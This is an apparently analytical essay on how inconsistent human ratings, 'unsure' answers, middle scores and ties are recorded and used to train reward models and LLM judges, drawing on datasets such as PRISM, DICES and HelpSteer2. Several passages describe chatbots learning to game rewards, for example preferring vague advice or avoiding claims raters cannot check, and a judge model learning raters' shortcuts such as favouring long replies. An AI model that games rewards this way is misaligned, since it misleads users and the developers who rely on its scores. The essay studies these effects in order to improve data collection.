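One analysis of PRISM compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to replies to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent), the scores differed by at least 15 points, the threshold for counting a pair as inconsistent. In the most striking case, one participant said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

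However, many of the 136 pairs didn't involve the same reply. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed them down in steps:

| Requirement | Inconsistent pairs left |
|---|---|
| Similar prompts, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical replies as well | 65 |
| Same model as well | 44 |

About half of the pairs were excluded because the two replies were worded differently. Some may have differed only slightly, but rating two different replies differently isn't a contradiction. The last step may be too strict, since identical replies arguably deserve the same score even when different models wrote them.

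Ordinary imprecision could account for how many inconsistencies Ghafouri and colleagues found, but probably not for the largest ones. Suppose a careful rater's scores for the same reply vary around her real opinion with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, which is plausible on a slider that hides the numbers. Two of her scores would then differ by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases, about the rate in their study. But those inconsistent pairs would differ by only about 20 points on average, and the 44 strictest cases differed by 35.

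Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories. They called a case a non-attitude if they could see no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference if the rater might have weighed conflicting considerations differently each time. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. They classed scores that suggested confusion or inattention as measurement artifacts, and used the last category for real opinions that weren't yet settled.

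| Type of exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Real but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **44** | **25** | **14** | **4** | **1** |

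The 25 non-attitudes make up 57 percent of these inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases because the scores conflicted, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings. The 683 pairs include different replies, so 25 out of 683, or less than 4 percent, isn't a usable rate either. The three scores for the greeting also form three pairs, so one person may account for three of the 25.

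The table may also overstate how informative the link between content and category is. The coders called something a non-attitude because its content gave no basis for a preference, so greetings were almost bound to end up in that category. The label is doubtful for factual exchanges. One person rated an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache 89 and then 15. A reader can judge whether such an explanation is good, so not knowing the rules or not reading carefully would explain the gap at least as well.

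PRISM's layout could also explain some of these cases. Participants rated the opening replies side by side, so the same greeting could be the best of four on one occasion and the worst of four on another. A participant who used the sliders to rank the replies could deliberately give it 100 and later 10. The scores would look absolute but differ because the greeting was being compared with different replies.

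### Where the 56.4 percent comes from

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of her similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9 percent, though both figures could be correct if a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs. For example, if two people have one pair each and are inconsistent on it, and a third has eight pairs and is consistent on all of them, the median rate is 100 percent and the overall rate is 20 percent.

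More likely, the two figures describe different sets of pairs. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues use the same similarity threshold and count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9 percent are inconsistent. A median of 56.4 percent fits this larger set well. They don't explain how this set relates to the 683 pairs.

Another figure supports the same conclusion. Alongside the 683 pairs, the paper reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all candidate pairs. If that were the average for the 683 pairs, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by about 63 points on average, even if every other pair differed by 14.

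The larger set seems to consist mostly of different replies to the same prompt. The 7,978 conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed contain about 3.7 rated opening replies each, which makes roughly 40,000 pairs within conversations, close to 43,933. Both analyses also have 1,396 participants. If this is right, the 56.4 percent mainly shows that people give different scores to different replies, as PRISM asked them to, and shouldn't count as evidence that the typical rater contradicts herself.

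### No opinion or no attention?

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has fewer of these problems with matching. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words:

| Subject of both prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% |
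| Finding weaknesses in an app by reverse engineering | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% |

One person rated one version of the reactor prompt 100 and the other version 0. Ghafouri and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that people form their judgments on the spot from whichever words stand out.

The pattern also fits satisficing theory, because the technical prompts are harder to understand. But there are only three pairs, and most people rated both Goldman Sachs prompts close to 0, which left little room for a large gap between them.

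Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rating inconsistencies are not simply due to inattention, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. They present no figures for this. As with trap questions in surveys, passing such checks rules out only gross inattention.

They also argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistencies because these depend on wording and content. But effort depends on content too. As satisficing theory predicts, people may stop paying attention to greetings because greetings are boring, and struggle with reactor prompts because those prompts are hard.

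Ghafouri and colleagues' own coding shows how difficult the two explanations are to separate. When a model repeated the user's words, one participant rated the reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. They inferred that the participant hadn't read the reply the first time. Not reading the reply could also explain ratings of 10 and 100 for a greeting, but they classed that case as a non-attitude because of the subject of the exchange.

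An experiment could better distinguish low effort from having no view. A developer could repeat some replies during normal work and, for a random half of the raters, pay a bonus for consistency or allow more time. If those raters scored greetings more consistently, the cause of the inconsistency was probably low effort; if not, raters may have had no view to report. The test would be cheap, since Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only 5 to 8 percent of items, at least 20 items apart. At 50 cents per rating, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. However, the test wouldn't detect a rater who enters 4 every time, because her scores are perfectly consistent.

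Consistency is an even less reliable sign of care in their final analysis. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected for random prompts she rated}}$$

People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, and conclude that inconsistent raters are too permissive.

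But prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. A strict rater who scores four prompts about self-harm 95, 95, 100 and 100 has low variance within the theme, while a rater who distinguishes among them with 40, 60, 80 and 100 has high variance. People who rate everything on a sensitive theme near the top therefore tend to score better on the ratio, and at least part of the 13.2-point gap may come from how the ratio is calculated. Filtering raters by this ratio could remove some of the most discerning ones.

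Other evidence also suggests that PRISM ratings contain real opinions. People who cared relatively more about a quality, such as creativity, gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Chen and colleagues put the average strength of this link at 0.93, compared with −0.06 when they paired each priority with a different quality. Random answers wouldn't produce that pattern. The link is modest, and personal information improved predictions of which reply a participant would rate higher by at most 0.13 percentage points. Participants could still have had real views, because personal information would also add little if they agreed about which replies are good.

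### "I don't know" beside a slider

The experiment by Ou and colleagues, from LMU Munich and the University of Bayreuth, gives a more direct comparison between the middle of a scale and a don't-know option. They wrote the paper in 2022 and released it in 2026. Participants helped software improve summaries of news articles or the colours of photos by judging its output, round after round, until they were satisfied or had completed 20 rounds. Each person used one of six interfaces, with 30 people per interface for each kind of task:

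- a slider for a single result
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several results
- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with ties on a labelled scale

All six included "I don't know".

The researchers compared how often people moved a slider to its midpoint with how often they chose "I don't know". The difference was not significant (p = 0.219), and they took this to confirm earlier work that found the two equivalent. But a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no difference. The Bayes factor was 0.638, meaning the data are only about 1.6 times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one, which is very weak evidence that the two are equivalent.

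The sample was also small. Judging from the test statistics, only 35 people contributed to the comparison. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect size runs from −0.55 to 0.13, where 0 means no difference, so the true difference could be large. The researchers also say that the comparison included the ranking without ties, which has no slider, so it isn't clear exactly what they counted.

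Even a perfect match in frequency wouldn't show that the two answers mean the same thing. If ten people put the slider in the middle for a mediocre summary, and ten others choose "I don't know" because they can't judge a summary of a sports story, the counts are equal even though only the first group has an opinion of the summary. Ou and colleagues seem to recognise this. They advise designers to offer separate options for being indifferent and for having no preference, because people may misuse a centred slider when they don't know how to answer.

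The finding about ties is clearer. In the text task, people who had to rank summaries without ties chose "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could rank two summaries equally. Many of them had probably judged the summaries equally good and couldn't say so. Their "I don't know" would then have hidden a considered judgment, the reverse of a midpoint answer that hides a "don't know". But this finding is about ties between summaries, and a rater who finds a single reply mediocre can already say so with a middle score.

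Participants also rated whether "I don't know" had helped them express their feedback more precisely, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 100 for "strongly agree". These are the averages from the researchers' statistical models:

| Interface | Text summaries | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two, ties allowed | 36 | 47 |
| Several sliders | 37 | 41 |
| Ranking, no ties | 44 | 43 |
| Ranking, ties allowed | 36 | 36 |
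| Ranking on a labelled scale, ties allowed | 39 | 22 |

Every average is below 50. People with a single slider, the interface closest to an ordinary rating form, found the option significantly less helpful than people with several sliders did. But they were judging whether they liked a photo or a summary, which most people can do. A rater judging whether a reply about food safety is correct may need "I don't know" much more often.

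### Do model judges satisfice?

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to score replies. Suppose one of these models gives 70 of every 100 replies a 4. The same pattern in a human rater would look like satisficing.

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, applied the theory to models by analogy. He had three sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model family, classify 816 biomedical papers as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. He then borrowed three checks from survey research: changing the letter assigned to each option, reordering the options, and asking which categories did not describe the paper.

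Between 5 and 25 percent of the labels changed under these checks, and larger models were more stable. Experts had classified 79 percent of the papers as new findings, so a model that always chose that label would have been right most of the time, much like the rater who always enters 4. In the rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable. But Li tested classification rather than quality scores, and newer models may be more stable. The reversed question is also harder because each of its options combines two categories, so some of the changes may be plain mistakes.

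These results resemble satisficing but have different causes. A person may pick the first acceptable option without reading the rest of the list. A language model processes the whole list before it answers, and Li attributes its sensitivity to order to how earlier options affect its processing of later ones. He also limited the models' answers to a single token, roughly one word, so they couldn't reason in writing or put in less effort.

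Difficulty and ability, two of the three causes of satisficing in Krosnick's theory, have reasonable counterparts in a model, but the third, motivation, doesn't. A model that scores a thousand replies separately doesn't get tired or eager to finish. A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring, like the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, has a closer counterpart to motivation, because the length of its reasoning can vary. If it wrote less about some replies and scored them less accurately as a result, its behaviour could fairly be called "satisficing", though that wouldn't mean it wished to save effort.

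Clustering at the midpoint can even be the best strategy for a model. Suppose half of a set of replies deserve a 1 and half a 5, and a reward model can't distinguish them. If it gives them all a 3, its average squared error is 4, compared with 8 if it gives them all a 1 or all a 5. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore learn to give them a 3, although none of them deserves it. The model is optimizing when it does this, and the middle score reflects its uncertainty.

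A model judge's scores could also cluster because it learned from people whose scores did. If tired raters gave most replies a 4, a model trained to predict their scores would do the same, even though it doesn't get tired. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that agreement between model judges and human raters is meaningless when the humans had no real preference. That warning can't apply to purely random ratings, because no judge could predict them well enough to agree with them closely. The danger is greater when raters share a shortcut, such as favouring long replies. A judge that learned the same shortcut would agree with them closely, and a developer might take that agreement as proof that both were judging quality.

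## How middle scores, "unsure" answers and ties enter training data

A model trained on human ratings learns only from what the developer stores, and most training methods require each rating to be a number. If raters can answer "unsure", the developer has to decide what to do with those answers, and that decision can change which of two responses gets the higher score.

Suppose ten raters score two replies to the rice question. Reply A names the bacterium, explains why boiling doesn't kill it and gives a limit in days. Five raters give it a 5. The other five don't know whether the limit is right and answer "unsure". Reply B says only that old leftovers can be risky and that the user should throw the rice away if in doubt. All ten raters feel able to judge that, and they give B eight 4s and two 5s.

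If the developer stores each "unsure" as a 3, the averages are

$$A = \frac{5\times5+5\times3}{10} = 4.0, \qquad B = \frac{8\times4+2\times5}{10} = 4.2$$

and B comes out ahead. If the developer leaves the "unsure" answers out, A averages 5.0 and B still averages 4.2, so the order reverses.

The correct order of A and B depends on how the five unsure raters would have scored A if they had looked up the facts. A would beat B if their scores averaged more than 3.4. That seems likely, since everyone who scored A gave it full marks, but those raters may have been easily impressed.

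Storing "unsure" as a 3 counts against A because A makes claims that take knowledge to judge. B avoids the penalty by being vague. A chatbot trained on many scores like these could learn that vague advice scores better.

### Why a reward model learns the average

Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer2 reward model to minimize squared error. For a response with ratings $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the best prediction $f$ is the one at which the slope of the total squared error is zero:

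$$\frac{d}{df}\sum_i (y_i-f)^2 = -2\sum_i (y_i-f) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

With the 3s included, the best prediction for A is therefore 4, a score no rater gave it. Predicting 4 gives a total squared error of 10, while predicting 3 or 5 gives 20.

A reward model doesn't learn each response separately, though. It learns roughly the average score of responses that look alike to it. Suppose a share $u$ of raters have no view on a certain kind of response, and the others give it an average of $m$. If the developer stores "no view" as a 3, the model learns to predict

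$$(1-u)\,m + 3u$$

If half the raters have no view on replies about microbiology, the model will predict 4 for replies that deserve a 5, and 2 for replies that deserve a 1. It still ranks the good replies above the bad ones, but the gap between them shrinks from four points to two. When a developer filters responses on many subjects, an excellent reply about microbiology, at 4, would rank below a good reply about holiday plans, at 4.2. A dangerous reply about microbiology, at 2, would rank above a harmless but badly written poem, at 1.

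If training penalizes the absolute error instead of its square, as the reward formula in Nemotron 3 Nano does, the best single prediction is the median. If four of ten raters have no view and are stored as 3s, and the other six give a 5, the median is 5. With six 3s and four 5s, it is 3. One or two more unsure raters could move the prediction by two points.

### Four ways to treat "unsure"

A developer can drop the "unsure" answers, store them as the middle score, give uncertain ratings less weight, or treat "unsure" as a separate outcome. The table applies each treatment to the two replies. For the weighted version, suppose the form made the five unsure raters guess, and they gave A three 4s and two 3s.

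| Treatment | Reply A | Reply B | What the developer assumes about the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 5.0 | 4.2 | They would have agreed with the others |
| Store as 3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | They would have averaged 3 |
| Count each guess as a quarter of a rating | 4.7 | 4.2 | Their guesses are noisy but right on average |
| Separate outcome | 5.0, with 50% unsure | 4.2, with 0% unsure | Nothing, until the developer needs a single number |

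Dropping "unsure" answers is simple, and it works well if the unsure raters resemble the others. If they don't, dropping their answers introduces the same selection bias that affects surveys with a don't-know option. It also hides how little evidence supports a score, because a 5.0 from five raters looks the same as a 5.0 from ten.

Storing the answers as 3s keeps all ten raters, but 3 is usually a poor guess. Suppose again that 10 percent of replies deserve a 3, 40 percent a 4 and 50 percent a 5, for an average of 4.4. A developer who knows nothing else about reply A should fill each gap with 4.4, which would give A an average of 4.7. A 3 is a bad score on this form, so storing 3s would record five bad scores from people who said nothing against A.

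To weight by certainty, the developer needs a score and some measure of how sure the rater was. The HelpSteer2 form collects both for correctness. If the guesses are right on average, the best weights are proportional to one over the variance of the rater's error. If sure raters are typically off by half a point and unsure raters by a whole point, an unsure rating should count a quarter as much:

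$$\frac{5\times5 + 0.25\times(4+4+4+3+3)}{5 + 0.25\times5} = \frac{29.5}{6.25} = 4.72$$

Weighting reduces the effect of noisy guesses, but it doesn't correct guesses that are all biased in the same direction. Raters who don't know the facts may enter a typical score, or give higher scores to answers that sound confident. People also differ in how readily they admit to being unsure, so the weights would favour overconfident raters.

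Ghafouri and colleagues propose a related scheme that depends on why a rating is unreliable. They would exclude or down-weight ratings from people with no real preference. They would cautiously use ratings that people made up on the spot, because these still carry some information. They think it can be defensible, for instance, to train on a weak preference when someone chooses one response over another in 75 percent of contexts. Where the form caused the problem, they would fix the form or screen the raters. This is sensible in principle, but the developer first has to know which problem each rating has, and can rarely tell from the scores alone.

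The fourth treatment keeps the most information. The model makes two predictions for each response, the probability $p$ that a rater will be unsure and the average score $f$ from raters who aren't. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_{\text{unsure}}\log p \;-\sum_{\text{scored}}\log(1-p) \;+\sum_{\text{scored}}(y_i-f)^2$$

For reply A, the best values are $p = 0.5$ and $f = 5.0$. This is the same score the developer would get by dropping the "unsure" answers, so it has the same selection bias. But the developer can see that half the raters couldn't judge A, and can send the reply to a food scientist.

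The same difficulty arises when the developer trains a chatbot and needs one reward per response. If the reward doesn't depend on $p$, the chatbot may learn to make claims that impress the few raters who feel qualified to score them. If a high $p$ lowers the reward, the chatbot may learn to avoid anything that raters find hard to check. $p$ also depends on who is rating, and might be zero among ten food scientists.

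### "Unsure" in a safety dataset

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a large set of ratings in which people could answer "unsure". The raters judged conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

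Raters answered 16 safety questions about each reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of the chatbot's policies. They could answer "no" (safe), "yes" (unsafe) or "unsure".

Aroyo and colleagues then combined each rater's 16 answers into one overall label:

1. If she answered "yes" to any question, the label is "unsafe".
2. If she never answered "yes" but answered "unsure" at least once, the label is "unsure".
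3. If she answered "no" to everything, the label is "safe".

Of the 36,400 overall labels, just over 60 percent were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

The 6 percent is the share of overall labels that are "unsure", not the share of individual answers. A rater who is unsure about one question and answers "no" to the other 15 gets the label "unsure". If every rater with that label had been unsure only once, "unsure" would make up only about 0.4 percent of all answers. The rule also hides some doubt, because a rater who was unsure about five questions and said "yes" to a sixth gets the label "unsafe".

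Anyone who wants a simple measure of how unsafe the chatbot is must still turn "unsure" into something else. The next table shows the results of four ways to do this, for the whole dataset and for an invented conversation that 48 raters label safe, 46 unsafe and 10 unsure.

| "Unsure" counts as | Unsafe share, all labels | Unsafe share, invented conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 33% | 44% |
| Nothing (left out) | 35% | 49% |
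| Half unsafe | 36% | 49% |
| Unsafe | 39% | 54% |

The choice of rule changes the overall figure by at most six points. But if the developer removes every reply that at least half the raters consider unsafe, the hypothetical reply would be kept under three of the rules and removed under the fourth.

One argument for counting "unsure" as unsafe is that letting a dangerous reply through may be worse than removing a harmless one. The DICES raters were also more lenient than the in-house safety experts who labelled the same conversations. In 30 percent of the conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the raters' majority label was "safe"; the reverse happened in 4 percent. But only 6 percent of labels were "unsure", so recoding them could close only part of that gap, and only if they were concentrated on the conversations where the two groups disagreed. The experts also write the guidelines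 for raters, so their labels reflect a policy as well as a judgment about harm.

How "unsure" is coded also affects how much raters seem to disagree. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used the 350 conversations to study whether people of the same age, gender or ethnicity agree more with one another than with everyone else. One of their measures was Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance. They treated any two labels as either the same or different, so "safe" and "unsure" counted as the same amount of disagreement as "safe" and "unsafe".

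If six of ten raters say "safe", three say "unsafe" and one says "unsure", 27 of the 45 pairs of raters (60 percent) disagree. Leaving out the unsure rater lowers this to 18 of 36 pairs (50 percent). The effect on alpha would be smaller, because the expected disagreement also changes. Still, a group whose members often answer "unsure" could look divided even when they hold no conflicting opinions.

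*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, keeps "unsure" as a third answer instead of turning it into a number. It uses the other part of the dataset, which has 990 conversations, and presents a single question about whether the reply is unsafe overall for any reason. In DICES, though, the overall label comes from applying the rule above to the answers to 24 narrower questions. A rater with one small doubt might well have answered "no" if asked the overall question, and a model that predicted that "no" would score lower.

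### Letting raters mark every reasonable score

A rater who has read a reply carefully may still think a 3 and a 4 are equally defensible. Answering "unsure" would be misleading, because she doesn't lack knowledge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this situation rating indeterminacy, meaning that a rater may consider more than one rating reasonable or correct.

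They compare two ways of asking. In forced choice, the rater picks exactly one option. In the alternative, she marks every option she finds reasonable, and together these form her response set. On a five-point form, response sets could distinguish several raters who would all enter a 3 if they had to pick one score:

| Response set | What the rater might be thinking |
|---|---|
| 3 | It's exactly average. |
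| 3, 4 | It's decent but padded. |
| 2, 3, 4 | It depends on how much the user already knows. |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | I have no idea whether it's right. |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. Someone might mark all five scores because she can't judge the reply, or because she thinks the criterion is so vague that any score is fair. A don't-know option would still help separate the two.

Forced choice loses information that nobody can recover from the answers alone. Suppose 100 people must say whether a reply is toxic, and 40 say "yes" and 60 say "no". Let $\beta$ be the probability that someone who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes" as reasonable. If $\beta$ is 0, 40 people accept "yes". If $\beta$ is 0.3, another 18 do, which makes 58. A developer who removes replies for which at least half the raters accept "yes" would remove this one only in the second case, although the recorded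 answers are the same in both.

Forcing a choice causes trouble when developers check a model judge against human raters. Suppose people consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable for borderline replies, but say "no" when they have to choose. One judge also says "no", but accepts only that answer as reasonable. Another says "yes" when it has to choose, but accepts both. The usual test, which counts matching answers, gives the first judge a higher score, although the second is closer to what people think.

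Guerdan and colleagues compared selecting a judge model by its agreement with forced choices and selecting one using response sets. They tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, coherence and toxicity. A judge selected using forced choices could perform as much as 31 percent worse than one selected using response sets. They measured performance by whether the judge would remove the same responses as people would and how accurately it estimated the share of responses with a given quality.

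The 31 percent is a worst case, and the human response sets were hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers collected response sets from the model judges, then tried values of $\beta$ for people within the range they had found for the models. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. The study therefore shows what happens if people resolve borderline cases differently from models, but not how often they do.

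Their first recommendation is to add an option for borderline cases and a rule for using it. A yes-or-no question could include a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever they find both answers reasonable. This middle category would have one defined meaning, unlike "unsure" in DICES. Where such an option isn't practical, they suggest collecting response sets, at least for a small sample. In their tests, 100 ratings collected both ways were enough to estimate $\beta$ and select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. That result assumes that $\beta$ is the same for every item in a task, which is unlikely if some items are much more ambiguous than others. They also acknowledge that marking several options takes raters more effort, and a tired rater could mark only one to avoid it.

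### A middle score is not a tie

A middle score puts one response at a point on a scale. A tie is a judgment about two responses, and means that the difference between them is too small to call. Neither one can be worked out from the other:

| What the rater thinks of the two replies | Scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both are excellent | 5 and 5 | Tie |
| Both are mediocre | 3 and 3 | Tie |
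| Both are dangerous | 1 and 1 | Tie |
| Both are good, but one is slightly clearer | 4 and 4 | The clearer one is better |
| She can't judge either | None | None |

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models on choices, has no place for ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two older models that do. One of them, published by Davidson in 1970, gives each response a strength $\lambda = e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. The probabilities are

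$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how readily raters declare a tie. If it is 0, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If the two responses are equally good, both strengths are $\lambda$ and they cancel:

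$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\lambda}{2\lambda+\nu\lambda} = \frac{\nu}{2+\nu}$$

With $\nu = 2$, two equally good responses tie half the time, which is the rate that Chen, Yang and colleagues assumed. It makes no difference whether both have a reward of 5 or both have a reward of 1. Only the gap between the rewards matters:

| Gap in reward | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
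| 0 | 25% (either one) | 50% | 25% (the other) |
| 1 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| 4 | 78% | 21% | 1% |

The other model, by Rao and Kupper (1967), assumes that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. In this model, a rater answers "don't know which" because they have examined both responses and found them close, not because they have no knowledge of the subject.

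Ties carry information because they indicate that two responses should get similar rewards, but developers often discard them. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested keeping them in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They trained models to translate and to summarize, with and without pairs of nearly equal quality. Adding these pairs made the results worse when ordinary DPO had to treat one response in each pair as the winner. Versions of DPO based on the two tie models could use the same pairs, marked as ties, without this decline.

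The researchers selected the ties automatically instead of asking people to declare them. For translation, they picked the two outputs with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure. For summaries, they used the pairs that a DPO-trained model could barely distinguish. The experiment shows that training can use close pairs, but human ties may also include pairs that a rater didn't understand or didn't bother to compare.

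### How coarse scores create ties

Developers can turn absolute scores into comparisons by counting the response with the higher score as the winner. Equal scores then become ties, and on a five-point scale there are many. If 10 percent of replies get a 3, 40 percent a 4 and 50 percent a 5, two replies picked at random will have the same score with probability

$$0.1^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.42$$

Many pairs of replies with the same score aren't close in quality. Suppose a rater's impression of a reply can fall anywhere on the scale and she rounds it to the nearest whole number. Replies at 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4, although she would easily choose between them if she saw them together. Rounding can also give different scores to replies she might well call a tie, such as a 4 and a 5 for replies at 4.4 and 4.6.

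Averaging over several raters can recover some of the detail lost to rounding, as long as their impressions differ a little. If impressions of two replies vary around 3.6 and 4.4 with a standard deviation of half a point, the average scores will approach 3.60 and 4.38, because the share of raters who round up or down depends on each reply's real position. If every rater had the same impression of a reply, they would all round to the same score and averaging would recover nothing.

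*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when language models score single responses, their scores also bunch near the top of the scale and ties are very common. When the researchers drew ten scores for each response, at least one in five differed from that response's most common score. Scoring the responses again would therefore break some ties, but a difference that comes only from randomness isn't evidence that either response is better.

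Errors in coding "unsure" carry over into the comparisons. If no rater can judge either reply in a pair and the developer stores every "unsure" as a 3, the pair becomes a tie, as though the raters had found the replies equally good. In the example of replies A and B, the 3s put A behind by 4.0 to 4.2, and the dataset would record a win for B. Anyone who later used only the pairs couldn't tell that the result depended on five people who had expressed no opinion.

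### "Both bad" and "cannot judge"

Some comparison forms let a rater say that both responses are bad. If the developer stores this answer as a tie, the data no longer shows that the rater thought both were bad. Suppose two replies both say that cooked rice is safe for ten days in the fridge. Training on a tie pushes the gap between their rewards towards zero, but nothing in Davidson's formula lowers either reward, so the chatbot doesn't learn that both replies are dangerous.

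A rater who marks two replies "both bad" may still think one is worse than the other. One reply might give ten days and the other a month, and the rater could reject both while knowing which is worse. Storing two low scores would record that both replies are bad, and a separate comparison would record which is less bad.

A rater who declares a tie has found that the gap is small, while one who answers "cannot judge" doesn't know how large it is. Ou and colleagues call the first indifference and the second incomplete preference. They list nine methods that use people's feedback to optimize a system, of which one can handle indifference and none can handle an incomplete preference.

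The wording of an option can blur the difference between a tie and an "unsure" answer. Ou and colleagues describe a well-known interface in which people watched two simulated robots do a backflip and chose the better one or "can't tell". They classify it as an interface that allows ties, but someone might press "can't tell" either because the backflips look equally good or because she doesn't know what a good backflip looks like.

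Davidson's model shows how much damage the confusion can do. Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 2 units of reward, and $\nu$ is 2. Among raters who can judge them, 53 percent choose A, 39 percent declare a tie and 7 percent choose B. Now suppose that half of all raters can't judge, and the developer stores their answers as ties:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
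| "Cannot judge" left out | 53% | 39% | 7% | 2.0 |
| "Cannot judge" stored as a tie | 27% | 70% | 4% | 0.9 |

The estimated gap falls by more than half, even though the raters who could judge the replies haven't changed their minds. The estimate in the last row keeps $\nu$ fixed at 2. If the developer also estimates $\nu$ from the data, the gap can return to 2.0, because it then depends only on the ratio of wins to losses. But $\nu$ rises to about 7, which implies that equally good replies tie 78 percent of the time. That would be wrong for subjects that everyone can judge, so a single $\nu$ can't fit both easy and hard subjects.

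Separate options on the form help only if the analysis keeps them separate. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. They then compared each model's ranking of 16 values with its choices in moral dilemmas. In one version, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and did so for 48 to 100 percent of the pairs. The researchers excluded both answers when they built the rankings.

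For one large Llama model, the correlation between stated values and choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the value questions allowed the extra answers but the dilemmas still required a choice. When the dilemmas allowed them too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because so few definite choices remained. The results are weak evidence of how human raters would behave, since the study tested only language models, but they show that the same models look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the researchers collect and discard. Because the researchers discarded "equal preference" together with "depends", their rankings don't distinguish a model that considers two values equally important from one whose answer would change with the situation.
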